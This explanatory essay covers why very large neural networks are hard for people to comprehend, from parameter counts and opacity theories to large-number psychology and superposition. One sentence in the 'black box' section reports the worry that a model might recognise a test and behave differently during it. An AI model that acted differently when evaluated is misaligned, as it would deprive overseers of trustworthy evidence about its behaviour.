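# Why People Struggle to Comprehend Very Large Neural Networks, and How This Affects Trust in AI

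## Networks, parameters, and what understanding and trust mean here

Large neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other artificial intelligence (AI) that people now use. Such a network has billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, whose values come from data instead of a programmer. Nobody can read that many numbers, and the people who train a network often cannot say why it gave one answer rather than another. Beisbart (2026) notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even computer scientists struggle to explain certain outputs.

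Many people now act on the output of AI systems. Someone who cannot follow how a system works has to decide in some other way how much to trust its output, and may trust it too much or too little. Whether the size of the networks pushes people in either direction is partly a question for psychology, but it is hard to discuss without some idea of what a network is.

### A network with 26 parameters

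A very small network could predict whether it will rain from three inputs: temperature, humidity and air pressure, each rescaled to a small number. It has two outputs, a score for rain and a score for dry weather. Four more units lie between the inputs and outputs. Practitioners call these units hidden, meaning only that they are neither inputs nor outputs. The inputs, hidden units and outputs form three rows, called layers.

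A hidden unit multiplies each input by a number specific to that connection, adds up the products, and adds one more number, its bias. If the total is positive, the unit passes it on; otherwise, it passes on zero. With inputs of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, multipliers of 0.4, 1.0 and −0.5, and a bias of 0.1, the total is 0.2 + 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.0, so the unit passes on 1.0. Other networks use other rules for this last step, but without some rule of this kind, any number of layers would amount to a single weighted sum. The two outputs then do the same arithmetic on the values from the four hidden units, but they pass on the total even if it is negative.

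Three inputs and four hidden units make 12 connections, and the hidden units have 4 biases. The four hidden units and two outputs make another 8 connections, and the outputs have 2 biases. The network therefore has 12 + 4 + 8 + 2 = 26 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. People in the field also loosely call all of these weights, including the biases.

At the start the parameters have random values and the guesses are worthless. Training improves them in small steps. Suppose the network gave rain a score of 0.6 on a day when it rained, so the right answer was 1. A common measure of error is the square of the difference, here 0.16. Calculus gives the rate at which this error changes with the multiplier between the hidden unit above, which passed on 1.0, and the rain output. That rate is 2 × (0.6 − 1) × 1.0 = −0.8. Because the rate is negative, raising the multiplier slightly would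 reduce the error. The training procedure therefore raises it by the size of the rate times a small step size. With a step size of 0.05, the multiplier goes up by 0.04. If nothing else changed, the score would rise to 0.64 and the error would fall to about 0.13. But the procedure calculates a rate for each of the 26 parameters and changes them all at once, then repeats this with the next day's weather.

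A hidden unit ends up responding to whatever mixture of temperature, humidity and pressure happened to reduce the error, and no one decides what it should stand for.

Language models learn in the same way from text. They read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they output a score for every token that might come next. Their layers are more elaborate than the rain network's and let the calculation draw on earlier tokens, but most of it is still multiplying and adding. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how the model predicts the next word trillions of times, and how an algorithm nudges the parameters after each attempt so that the correct word becomes slightly more likely. The text comes from a training corpus far larger than anyone could read.

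### From 26 to trillions

Parameter counts climb quickly because each unit in one layer can connect to every unit in the next. If 10,000 units all feed into a layer of another 10,000, that layer has 100 million multipliers and 10,000 biases. A hundred such layers hold about ten billion parameters.

Published models go well beyond that. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes Trinity Large, a model from January 2026 with 400 billion parameters. The start-up Arcee AI released it with open weights, which means that anyone may download the parameters. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released open weights for a model with 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The Chinese company Moonshot AI had already released a larger model, Kimi K3, in July. Its model card, or data sheet, lists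 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on model design, called the model the largest open-weight release up to then.

The quoted size of a "mixture-of-experts" model can differ by a factor of 25 or more, depending on whether it includes all the parameters or only those used for each token. In these models, which include Kimi K3 and Trinity Large, most of the parameters belong to separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, and about 104 billion parameters, under 4 percent of the total, are active for each token. Trinity Large uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters.

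Kimi K3 is also a fair guide to the scale of the leading models, since it finished just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. The public has mostly guesses about the size of the leaders themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces a ranking from 1 September 2026 in which the top four models were all closed, with parameters that outsiders cannot download. In 2023, GPT-4 became the first OpenAI model whose parameter count the company kept secret, as the technology news site The Decoder noted. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the model itself, including its size.

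Outsiders try to infer the sizes of closed models. Thompson, who compiles a table of model sizes, reports a method from Bojie Li of Pine AI. Li measured how the number of facts a model can recall rises with size across 89 open-weight models, then used that relation to estimate the size of closed ones. The method gives about 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a 90 percent range from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion, and about 720 billion for the older GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* had estimated about 200 billion for GPT-4o from its speed and price, and warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. Other figures are rumours. 凤凰网's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, passed on a leaker's figure of 10 trillion for GPT-6 before that model came out. The two newer models probably have trillions of parameters,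 but a firmer number would have to come from the developer.

### Size, mechanism and secrets

A person can fail to grasp a large network in at least three ways. They may have no sense of how large a number 2.8 trillion is. They may not know how the network turns a question into an answer. Or they may lack facts that the developer keeps private, such as the parameter count of GPT-5.5. These problems often occur together, and people tend to complain about them together, but they need different remedies. A good comparison might help someone grasp the size of a number, but it cannot supply facts that the developer has not shared.

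The sociologist Jenna Burrell drew similar distinctions in 2016 in *How the machine 'thinks'*, using a spam filter and a small network that reads handwritten digits as examples. The paper identifies three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. The second is technical illiteracy: most people cannot read code, so a system that is clear to a programmer may be opaque to them. The third is machine learning itself. A procedure that optimises very many numbers at once does not work in the kind or size of steps that people reason in, so even the programmer can fail to understand its results. Disclosure addresses secrecy and teaching addresses illiteracy, but neither addresses the third source. The paper does not treat the difficulty of grasping size as a separate source. It treats scale as a reason the mechanism is hard to follow, but someone might understand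 the rain network perfectly and still have no sense of how large a trillion is.

Philosophers had discussed this earlier in connection with computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gave the definition that most later writers start from. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. People can overcome opacity by learning, unless it is essential. Humphreys thought that most computational science is essentially opaque to humans, because the calculations are too fast and too many for any person or group to examine.

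A trained network seems to fit this definition exactly, but the definition depends on which elements count as relevant. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds a problem whether the elements are large or small. If they are large, there are few of them and a scientist can know them. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart had climate simulations in mind, but the same problem arises for neural networks. At a coarse level, Kimi K3 handles a token in 93 steps, one per layer, and a researcher with the weights can record the result of every step. It also performs something like a hundred billion multiplications, hardly any of which would interest anyone individually.

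In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a revised definition, under which a process is opaque if people cannot check its correctness by hand. This has some appeal for simulations, but it misses what bothers people about networks, because hardly anyone doubts the arithmetic. In the rain network, a patient reader can check every product with a pencil and still not know what the third hidden unit is for. Beisbart's own definition suits this case better. Under it, a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise, whereas Humphreys's definition is about having an inventory of the process.

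Researchers also disagree about where opacity comes from. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that the usual accounts trace it to a limitation of the observer, such as missing skill or human nature, and argues that some opacity has other origins. We use the word broadly here: a system is opaque to a person who cannot follow its workings, whatever the cause.

### The dispute over the "black box"

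Popular accounts usually put this more bluntly and call the models black boxes. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026), a blog post by a self-described armchair researcher, describes a university event where the physicist Barak Shoshany asked the audience which groups fully understand how models such as GPT or Claude work. The options included computer scientists, employees of the big laboratories, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Shoshany's answer was that no one does, and that AIs are black boxes. On this view, developers train or "grow" a model and never write the rules by which it answers, so they have a very limited idea of what it has learned. Testing cannot make up for that if the model recognises a test and behaves differently during it.

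Henry, who came to the same event to argue that AI is not a black box, accepts that no one fully understands the models. Henry objects to the label, which combines the claim that people cannot look inside with the claim that they have not finished making sense of what they see. The first claim is true for a customer who sends text to a company's server and gets text back, but not for anyone with the weights, who can read the model's internal state layer by layer. The second is true but ordinary in a young science. Nobody calls a worm with 302 neurons a black box, even though, as Henry points out, biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does.

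The distinction is a good one, and it fits what specialists say. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine that training a model is like growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works. Wattenberg also said that the field is well ahead of where it was five years ago. But the worm example partly undercuts the argument. If four decades with a full diagram of 302 neurons have not settled how the animal works, access to trillions of parameters may not bring understanding soon. The parameters are unlabelled, and a network can store many patterns in overlapping form, which researchers call superposition. Outsiders also cannot get the weights of the top-ranked closed models, so mainly the developers have the access Henry describes.

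The remaining dispute is smaller than the slogans suggest. Henry does not expect perfect understanding either, a position close to what Humphreys meant by essential opacity. The open issue is how much a partial account can explain, and whether that is enough for the purpose at hand. Interpretability researchers are trying to find out by describing a network's internal workings in terms people understand. It is currently fair to say that nobody fully understands these models, but a listener who hears "black box" may easily take it to mean that nobody can know anything about how they work, which is false.

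### Trust and reliance

How much any of this matters to a user depends on what they do with the system, and ordinary speech blurs the difference between trust and reliance. Trust is an attitude, the belief or feeling that one can depend on the system for a given task. Reliance is what a person does with the system's output, such as leaving home at the time a navigation app suggests. A driver in a strange city with no map may follow the app while trusting it very little, and another may trust it completely but take a different road for the view. An experiment that counts how often people accept a system's answers therefore measures reliance, and researchers can only infer trust from it.

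Suppose the app's arrival times are right to within five minutes on nine in ten ordinary trips, but on only half of the trips in snow. Overtrust is trust greater than the system's reliability on the task warrants, so a driver who is as sure of the app in a snowstorm as on a dry day overtrusts it. A driver who ignores it even on dry roads undertrusts it. A driver with calibrated trust is more confident in the app when it is more reliable for the task, and so allows extra time when it snows. This driver does not need to know how the app computes a route, although philosophers disagree about when trust requires such knowledge.

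The worry about very large networks rests on three steps. Size makes a network incomprehensible. People who do not comprehend it fall into mystification, treating it as magical or beyond explanation even though a partial explanation exists. Mystification then makes their trust diverge from the system's actual reliability, presumably by making them trust it too much. Any of these steps could fail. Size is not the only obstacle to comprehension, since secrecy would keep even a small model obscure, and the hidden units of a 26-parameter network have no obvious meaning either. People baffled by a model may respond with suspicion instead of awe, and those who are awed may still check its answers. Researchers have mostly studied the steps separately, in different people and with different systems, so good evidence for one step does not yet show that all three occur in sequence.

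## How people picture very large numbers, and what comparisons add

Someone who reads that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters learns little if "trillion" just means "a great many" to them. Whether a network's size makes it hard to comprehend therefore depends partly on how people understand large numbers in general. Psychologists have studied this using dots, number lines and government budgets. Their experiments did not involve AI, so any conclusion drawn from them about parameter counts is an inference.

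### The approximate number sense

Most people can see at a glance that a bowl of 10 cherries holds more than a bowl of 4. Psychologists attribute this to the approximate number system, or number sense, the ability to estimate quantities without counting. It does not depend on number words. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Numerical Cognition* notes that the Pirahã and Munduruku, peoples without a verbal counting system, can tell quantities apart when the ratio between them is large. They do less well than numerate adults when the ratio is close to one.

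Dietrich, Huber and Nuerk (2015), in *Methodological aspects to be considered when measuring the approximate number system (ANS)*, describe the usual theory, in which each quantity triggers brain activity that follows a bell curve, peaking at that quantity but also covering its neighbours. People seldom confuse 4 and 10 because their curves barely overlap, but the curves for 8 and 10 overlap a good deal. In the linear model, quantities are evenly spaced and the curves get wider as quantities grow. In the logarithmic model, the curves stay the same width but larger quantities sit closer together, so that every doubling covers the same distance and 100 is as far from 200 as 1 is from 2. Both models make nearly the same prediction, that how well people tell two quantities apart depends on the ratio between them and not on the gap.

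A number called the Weber fraction expresses how finely a person can discriminate. *Why do we differ in number sense?* gives a simple example: someone who can just tell 5 items from 7 has a Weber fraction of (7 − 5) / 5 = 0.4. Researchers often estimate the fraction, w, by fitting a formula to a person's answers about which of two sets, n₁ or n₂, is larger:

share correct = 1 − ½ erfc( |n₁ − n₂| / (√2 · w · √(n₁² + n₂²)) )

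Here erfc is a standard function that equals 1 when its input is 0 and falls towards 0 as the input grows. If the sets are equal, the formula gives one half, the same as guessing. With w at 0.15, it gives about 85 percent for 8 against 10, but only 54 percent for 98 against 100, even though the gap is 2 in both cases. For 80 against 100 it gives 85 percent again, because multiplying both quantities by ten leaves the fraction unchanged.

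The value of w is less certain than the formula suggests. *Impact of High Mathematics Education on the Number Sense* gives an average of 0.11 to 0.15 for educated adults. But *Comparing Numerical Comparison Tasks* (Guillaume and Van Rinsveld, 2018), a meta-analysis of 68 studies, found values for young adults from under 0.1 to over 0.6, a spread wide enough to raise doubts about the measure. If w is 0.6, the predicted success rate for comparing 8 with 10 drops to 60 percent.

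Even so, no plausible value of w would lead anyone to confuse a billion things with a trillion, because a trillion is a thousand times larger. If people have trouble with these numbers, the number sense cannot be the whole reason. People encounter such quantities as words or strings of digits, not as dots they can see, and have to connect those symbols to a size.

### Millions and billions on a line

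In 2013 the cognitive scientist David Landy, with Silbert and Goldin, asked American adults to mark large numbers on a line that ran from 1 thousand to 1 billion. A billion is a thousand millions, so 1 million belongs about 0.1 percent of the way along, or one millimetre from the left end of a metre-long line. About half of the participants placed the numbers roughly where they belong, and nearly all the others put 1 million about halfway. Nautilus, a science magazine, gives the share who chose the halfway point as about 35 percent and cautions that the samples were not large.

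The logarithmic model would also put 1 million halfway along the line, since 1 million is a thousand times 1 thousand and a thousandth of 1 billion. The two explanations differ in where they place other numbers, as the following positions show (each is a distance from the left end).

| How a person fills the line | 500 thousand | 1 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.05% | 0.1% | 50% |
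| Logarithmically | 45% | 50% | 95% |
| With equal room for each number word | 25% | 50% | 75% |

The participants who put 1 million in the middle then spaced numbers evenly within each half, as in the bottom row. They seem to have treated "thousand, million, billion" as a list with equal steps. According to Nautilus, people compared two numbers well when both used the same word, as 800 million and 2 million do. When the words differed, many went wrong, and saw hardly any gap between 2 billion and 980 million. Writing out the zeros did not help. This group also tended to be more optimistic about largely ineffective policies in imaginary political scenarios, so the error may also affect people's opinions.

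Later work complicates the division into two groups. Landy, Charlesworth and Ottmar (2016), in *Categories of Large Numbers in Line Estimation*, found jumps near the boundaries between number words in most or all participants. Accurate people exaggerated the differences within a category, such as the millions, while inaccurate people pulled their answers towards the category's centre. In a conference study, *The Challenge of Comprehending Very Large Numbers*, Bizer, Soroka and Gasparovic (2019) asked participants how many trash cans it would take to hold quantities of marbles ranging from 20,000 to 4 billion. Participants distinguished between orders of magnitude but not between values within them, which is roughly the reverse of the 2013 pattern. The result may differ because the task requires people to imagine a volume.

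People who misplace a million may simply not know the word well enough, so their error shouldn't be treated as a fixed limit of the mind. When Chesney and Matthews (2013), in *Knowledge on the line*, gave adults numbers in unfamiliar notation, their answers looked logarithmic, even over ranges that adults can normally place correctly. If unfamiliarity is the cause, people can learn. *Testing the effectiveness of a number-based classroom exercise* cites several studies in which short exercises improved estimates of large numbers, at least in tests given straight afterwards.

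On a line from 1 million to 1 trillion parameters, a neural network with 1 billion belongs 0.1 percent of the way along. A reader who spaces "million," "billion" and "trillion" equally would put it in the middle, and so picture it as half the size of the trillion-parameter model rather than a thousandth. This is a fairly direct inference from the 2013 experiments. The mistake does not obviously lead to awe, because it comes from overestimating the smaller model, not the larger one.

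### How much a larger number changes a judgement

Placing a number on a line is an odd task, and people may do better when the number matters to them. *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) reports four experiments that used government spending instead. The participants were Americans recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

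In the first experiment, 392 people read about a Covid-19 relief package and rated from 0 to 100 how effective it would be. Some read about a national package of either $100 billion or $2 trillion, and the rest read about payments to individual taxpayers of either $1,200 or $24,000. The larger sum was 20 times the smaller in both pairs, but it raised the average rating by about 36 points for the individual payments and by only about 10 for the national package.

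On a logarithmic scale, the distance between two numbers depends only on their ratio, so $1,200 is as far from $24,000 as $100 billion is from $2 trillion. If people pictured numbers on such a scale, the ratings should have risen by similar amounts. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues conclude that the mental scale must compress very large numbers even more than a logarithm does.

The result could also arise because most people can imagine what $24,000 would do for a household, but few know what a government can buy with $2 trillion. The national package also paid for much more than cheques, so the two pairs describe different things, as Boyce-Jacino and colleagues acknowledge. And a rating of effectiveness is an opinion about policy, which may not depend on how large a number feels. The result is hard to explain with a purely logarithmic account, but I don't think it refutes that account.

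The next two experiments had right and wrong answers. In one, 401 people saw the costs of eight government programmes for three seconds each, then ranked the programmes by cost from memory, with a $5 bonus for a perfect ranking. Half saw national costs, such as $600 million, and half saw the same costs per person, such as $2. Random guessing would put an average of 14 of the 28 pairs of programmes in the right order. People who saw national costs averaged 17.9 correct pairs, and those who saw costs per person averaged 19.2.

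Dollars per person are both small and familiar, so the researchers repeated the test on 399 people with a unit that nobody uses. One "capitol dome" was $20 million, the estimated cost of the materials in the dome of the US Capitol, and the programmes cost between 1 and 750 domes. People got an average of 19.9 pairs right with domes and 18.3 with national costs, so a unit can evidently help without being familiar.

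In the last experiment, 399 people chose which of two programmes to fund, one costing millions and the other billions. The programmes were otherwise equivalent in half of the pairs. Participants picked the cheaper one in 69 percent of choices when they saw costs per person, and in 63 percent when they saw national costs.

The improvements are real but small, and their cause is not quite settled. Boyce-Jacino and colleagues attribute them to the smaller numbers. But domes and costs per person also remove the words "million" and "billion", which confused many of Landy's participants. A person who sees "750" and "40" doesn't have to remember which word goes with which number, as they would with "$15 billion" and "$800 million".

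Ordinary mistakes suggest that people easily mix up words like "million" and "billion". Boyce-Jacino and colleagues mention that President Biden once described a $750 million programme as costing "almost $800 billion". The economist Dean Baker made a similar slip in *The AI Economics Don't Add Up* (2026). He complains that news articles print millions, billions and trillions without context, so he converts the sales that AI companies need into a number of 20-page papers. His lower estimate is 150 trillion papers a year. His higher estimate is half as much again, which is 225 trillion, but it appears as 225 million. Odic (2024) describes a theory that would fit such errors, although it concerns magnitudes in general. It holds that the mind stores a magnitude as a value and a scale, much as scientific notation does, so someone could remember the value but get the scale wrong.

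If a twentyfold difference in dollars changes opinions so little, a developer that announces 2 trillion parameters may not impress people much more than one that announces 100 billion. This is some evidence against the idea that the number itself produces awe, but government budgets differ greatly from chatbots, and the participants did not rate their trust in anything. Researchers could test the idea directly by telling one group of users that a model has 1 billion parameters and another group that the same model has 1 trillion, then comparing how much each group trusts its answers.

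### Perspective sentences and round numbers

A perspective sentence is a short comparison that puts an unfamiliar number in familiar terms, for example by restating a cost per person. In *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016) used a crowdsourcing system to collect such sentences for numbers from news articles. The sentences used ratios, ranks or changes of unit.

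One news story stated that Americans own almost 300 million firearms. The top-rated suggested comparison was about one firearm for every person in the United States. In three randomised experiments with more than 3,200 people, such comparisons helped readers recall numbers, estimate numbers they had not read, and notice when the researchers had altered a number.

In *To Put That in Perspective*, Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein (2018) tested sentences such as "695,000 square kilometers is about the size of Texas" on more than 1,000 people and found that the comparisons still improved comprehension six weeks later. However, Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein note in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (2022) that people who used a tool by Hullman and colleagues, which compared measurements with everyday objects, rated it as helpful, but the comparisons did not reliably improve their estimates. Readers'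 approval of a comparison is therefore weak evidence that it works. Goldstein and Hofman, both at Microsoft, worked on both favourable studies, so confirmation from other groups would be useful.

A perspective sentence for Kimi K3 might be "It has roughly 340 parameters for every person alive." This comparison reduces trillions to hundreds, as the comparison with domes did for billions of dollars, but it relies on readers having some sense of the world's population.

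Rounding is a simpler way to help readers remember numbers. Nguyen and colleagues showed 1,047 people three news excerpts with six numbers, either precise, such as 41,282, or rounded, such as 40,000. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 10 percent of the precise number, even for people who had seen only the rounded one. People who saw rounded numbers recalled 68 percent of them correctly, compared with 49 percent for people who saw precise numbers. When people had to calculate something from memory, such as the percentage of applicants a university admitted, 60 percent of answers were correct with rounded numbers and 27 percent with precise ones. Some of the worst errors had the right first digit but the wrong number of digits, such as 4,000 or 400,000 for 40,108. Here again, people seem to have remembered the value without its scale.

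The numbers in that experiment were far below a billion, but the advice probably applies to larger numbers too. It also suits outsiders' estimates of model size, which are uncertain. The estimate of 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 could be off by a factor of three either way, so rounding it to "about 10 trillion" makes it easier to remember without losing meaningful precision.

Specialists often manage without everyday comparisons. The astrophysicist Priyamvada Natarajan told Nautilus that she probably has a better sense of the mass of the sun than of an ounce, and recommended thinking about large numbers relative to each other. People who train networks may likewise be comfortable with the difference between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. If so, they largely grasp how big their models are, but they still cannot fully explain what the models do.

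### A city covered in paper

To convey the size of large AI models, Will Douglas Heaven's article "The new biologists" (*MIT Technology Review*, January 2026) uses the image of San Francisco covered in sheets of paper filled with numbers. Printed in 14-point type, a model with 200 billion parameters would fill 46 square miles.

The arithmetic holds up and the picture gives the right general size, but the exact area depends on how many digits one prints for each parameter. Forty-six square miles is about two billion sheets of US letter paper, which leaves 100 numbers for each sheet. A page of 14-point type with ordinary margins fits something like 2,500 characters, or 25 per number. If each parameter had only four decimal places, about 300 would fit on a sheet, and the paper would cover some 15 square miles, a third of the city.

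The area depends even more on the model. Heaven gives GPT-4o as an example of a 200-billion-parameter model, but that figure is an outside estimate. If the rival estimate of 720 billion is right, GPT-4o would need about 166 square miles. Kimi K3, whose size is public, would need about 640 square miles.

Another comparison is the time it would take to count the parameters. At one per second, without sleep, counting 200 billion would take about 6,300 years, which is longer than people have had writing. The mathematician Steven Strogatz also uses seconds to show how far apart the number words are. A million seconds is nearly 12 days, a billion is almost 32 years, and a trillion is about 31,700 years. This helps correct the mistake of spacing the words evenly, since almost everyone can see that 12 days is much less than half of 32 years. Counting Kimi K3's parameters would take about 89,000 years,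 a length of time that is itself hard to picture.

Ratios between models can also be hard to picture. According to Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of a New York Times article, training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took more than 50 million times as many calculations as training GPT-1, from 2018. Fifty million is hardly easier to picture than the original figures. The ratio to GPT-4, from 2023, is about 45, which most people can picture. These ratios compare training calculations, not parameters. Such comparisons are often impossible because about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no figure for training computation, according to Our World in Data.

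Heaven's article moves quickly from the paper city to the claims that nobody quite understands these models and that it is hard to know when to trust them. In it, Dan Mossing, a researcher at OpenAI, says "you can never really fully grasp it in a human brain". He may well be right, but the paper city is evidence only of the models' size. Heaven later concedes this, writing that the picture "only begins to get at their complexity".

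### Bees and brains

A tongue-in-cheek unit called beepower compares the size of models to honeybee brains. One beepower is a billion parameters, roughly the number of synapses, or connections between neurons, in a honeybee's forebrain. That estimate multiplies about 140,000 neurons by 7,000 synapses each, although the second figure comes from human brains. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, has 175 beepower, which makes it comparable to a hedgehog on this scale. Kimi K3 has 2,800. The human neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 140 trillion synapses, equivalent to 140,000 bees, or a few hives.

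Like the capitol dome, beepower makes it easier to rank things by replacing billions and trillions with smaller numbers in a single unit. But unlike a dome, which suggests nothing about what a programme achieves, a brain also suggests something about ability. A reader who learns that Kimi K3 is about 2 percent of a human neocortex by this measure might conclude that it has 2 percent of a person's intelligence, or that a model with 140 trillion parameters would think like a person, but neither conclusion follows. GPT-3 could write passable essays, for example, whereas a hedgehog cannot write but can find food and avoid a fox.

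Equating a parameter with a synapse is also rough. A synapse changes with use throughout an animal's life, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. In a mixture-of-experts model, it is also unclear whether to count all the parameters or only those used for each token. Kimi K3 has 2,800 beepower in total but uses only about 104 for each token.

People and neural networks differ even more in how much text they learn from. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) count about 100 trillion synapses in a human and estimate that a person learns from only about 200 million tokens. A common rule for training would pair a model of 1.5 trillion parameters with 30 trillion tokens, which is 150,000 times as much text. Vegesna and colleagues take this as a hint that networks should be far larger for the amount of text they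 learn from. They may be right, but this comparison is about how efficiently a system learns, which a count of bees does not convey.

These comparisons ignore how a model's parameters are arranged, and its abilities depend on that arrangement. If someone shuffled Kimi K3's parameters so that nearly every number ended up on the wrong connection, the model would produce nonsense, but it would still cover 640 square miles of paper, take 89,000 years to count and have 2,800 beepower.

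## Why reading the parameters does not explain the behaviour

Shuffling Kimi K3's parameters would ruin the model, so its abilities must depend on which number belongs to which connection. Anyone can download those numbers in their proper order, but a person can't work out the model's behaviour from them because the arithmetic is far too long to follow, and most of it would mean nothing even to someone who could follow it. This is relevant to the claim that size makes a network incomprehensible, which is the first step from size to overtrust. The evidence comes from specialists who study the internal workings of networks, so it applies to ordinary users indirectly at best.

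### Following the arithmetic by hand

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a strict standard for understanding a model, called simulatability. A model meets it if a person could use the input and the parameters to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. The 26-parameter rain network easily meets this standard. Each prediction needs 20 multiplications, 20 additions and four checks on whether a total is positive, which takes less than a minute at one operation per second.

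A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. For a model with 200 billion parameters, that is 400 billion operations per token. A person doing one per second would need about 12,700 years to produce a single token, and more than a million years for an answer of 100 tokens. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, but the calculation would still take about 6,600 years per token for Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, and a little over 800 for Trinity Large, which has 13 billion.

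Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective but argues that human limits leave little room for disagreement. A person who worked for a year without sleep could step through a dense model of about 16 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Simulatability depends on a model's size, not its type, so very long lists of rules and very deep decision trees also fail the test, and a compact neural network can be easier to follow than either.

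Passing this test explains little, however, because checking the rain network's arithmetic does not reveal what its hidden units are for. Lipton has a separate standard for this, decomposability, which requires an intuitive explanation for every input, parameter and calculation. A computer can do 400 billion operations in well under a second without supplying any of those explanations. Quanta Magazine compares full access to a model with having a perfect map of someone's brain and an electrode on every neuron. Researchers with this access to a model still cannot use it to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

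### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Researchers often call hidden units neurons. If each neuron stood for one recognisable thing, describing a network would be slow but straightforward: one could label the neurons and then read the connections between them. Some neurons do work this way. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, many neurons near the input respond to curves.

Another neuron in the same network is well known for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic. A single concept can also be spread across many neurons, which is called a distributed representation. Removing one of those neurons may change very little.

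Removing part of a neural network to see what stops working is not a reliable way to learn what that part does. Quanta Magazine describes cases in which researchers had strong evidence that one part of a model stored a concept, yet could alter the model's information about that concept by changing a different part. In other cases, researchers switched off a component and other components took over its function.

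*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for polysemantic neurons. A layer's state is a list of numbers, one per neuron, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. The paper treats a feature as a direction in that space, which need not line up with any one neuron. A well-known example comes from systems that represent words as lists of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", as though one direction stood for gender.

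A space has room for only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has dimensions, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer with a few thousand neurons could therefore in principle hold far more features than it has neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Because the directions overlap slightly, an active feature also registers faintly as other features, an effect called interference.

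### Three features in two dimensions

A layer with two neurons might represent three features, cat, car and boat, as arrows of length 1 drawn from the same point, 120 degrees apart. Each arrow's coordinates are the values the two neurons take when only that feature is present: (1, 0) for cat, (−0.5, 0.87) for car and (−0.5, −0.87) for boat. If several features are present, the neurons' values are the sum of those features' coordinates.

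To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that feature's arrow and adds the products. With only a cat in the photo, the reading for car is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5.

| In the photo | Cat reading | Car reading | Boat reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Cat, car and boat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None of them | 0 | 0 | 0 |

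If the next layer sets negative totals to zero, as the rain network's hidden units do, its output for a cat alone is exactly right. For a cat and a car, it removes the boat but leaves the cat and car at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel out and leave the earlier layer in the same state as an empty photo would, so no later layer can recover the difference.

Suppose two neurons together represent cats, cars and boats. The first neuron's activation rises for cats and falls for both cars and boats. The second's does not change for cats and moves in opposite directions for cars and boats. Someone who studied the neurons individually would be puzzled, even with perfect measurements, because neither has a simple label even though all three features are ordinary.

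The scheme is useful only if the features seldom occur together. If each appears independently in half of all photos, half of the photos contain at least two of them. If each appears in one photo in a hundred, only about 3 photos in 10,000 do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning, lists this rarity and a tolerance for small errors as conditions for superposition. It suggests that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions.

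Elhage and colleagues watched networks with a two-dimensional layer learn such arrangements from data with five features. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon. The researchers warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

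Later theory gives two reasons for this caution. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that Lecomte and colleagues found neurons can become polysemantic by accident, even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. A polysemantic neuron therefore does not prove superposition. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that some families of tasks require more neurons to compute the answers than to store them, which limits how much a network's computations can overlap.

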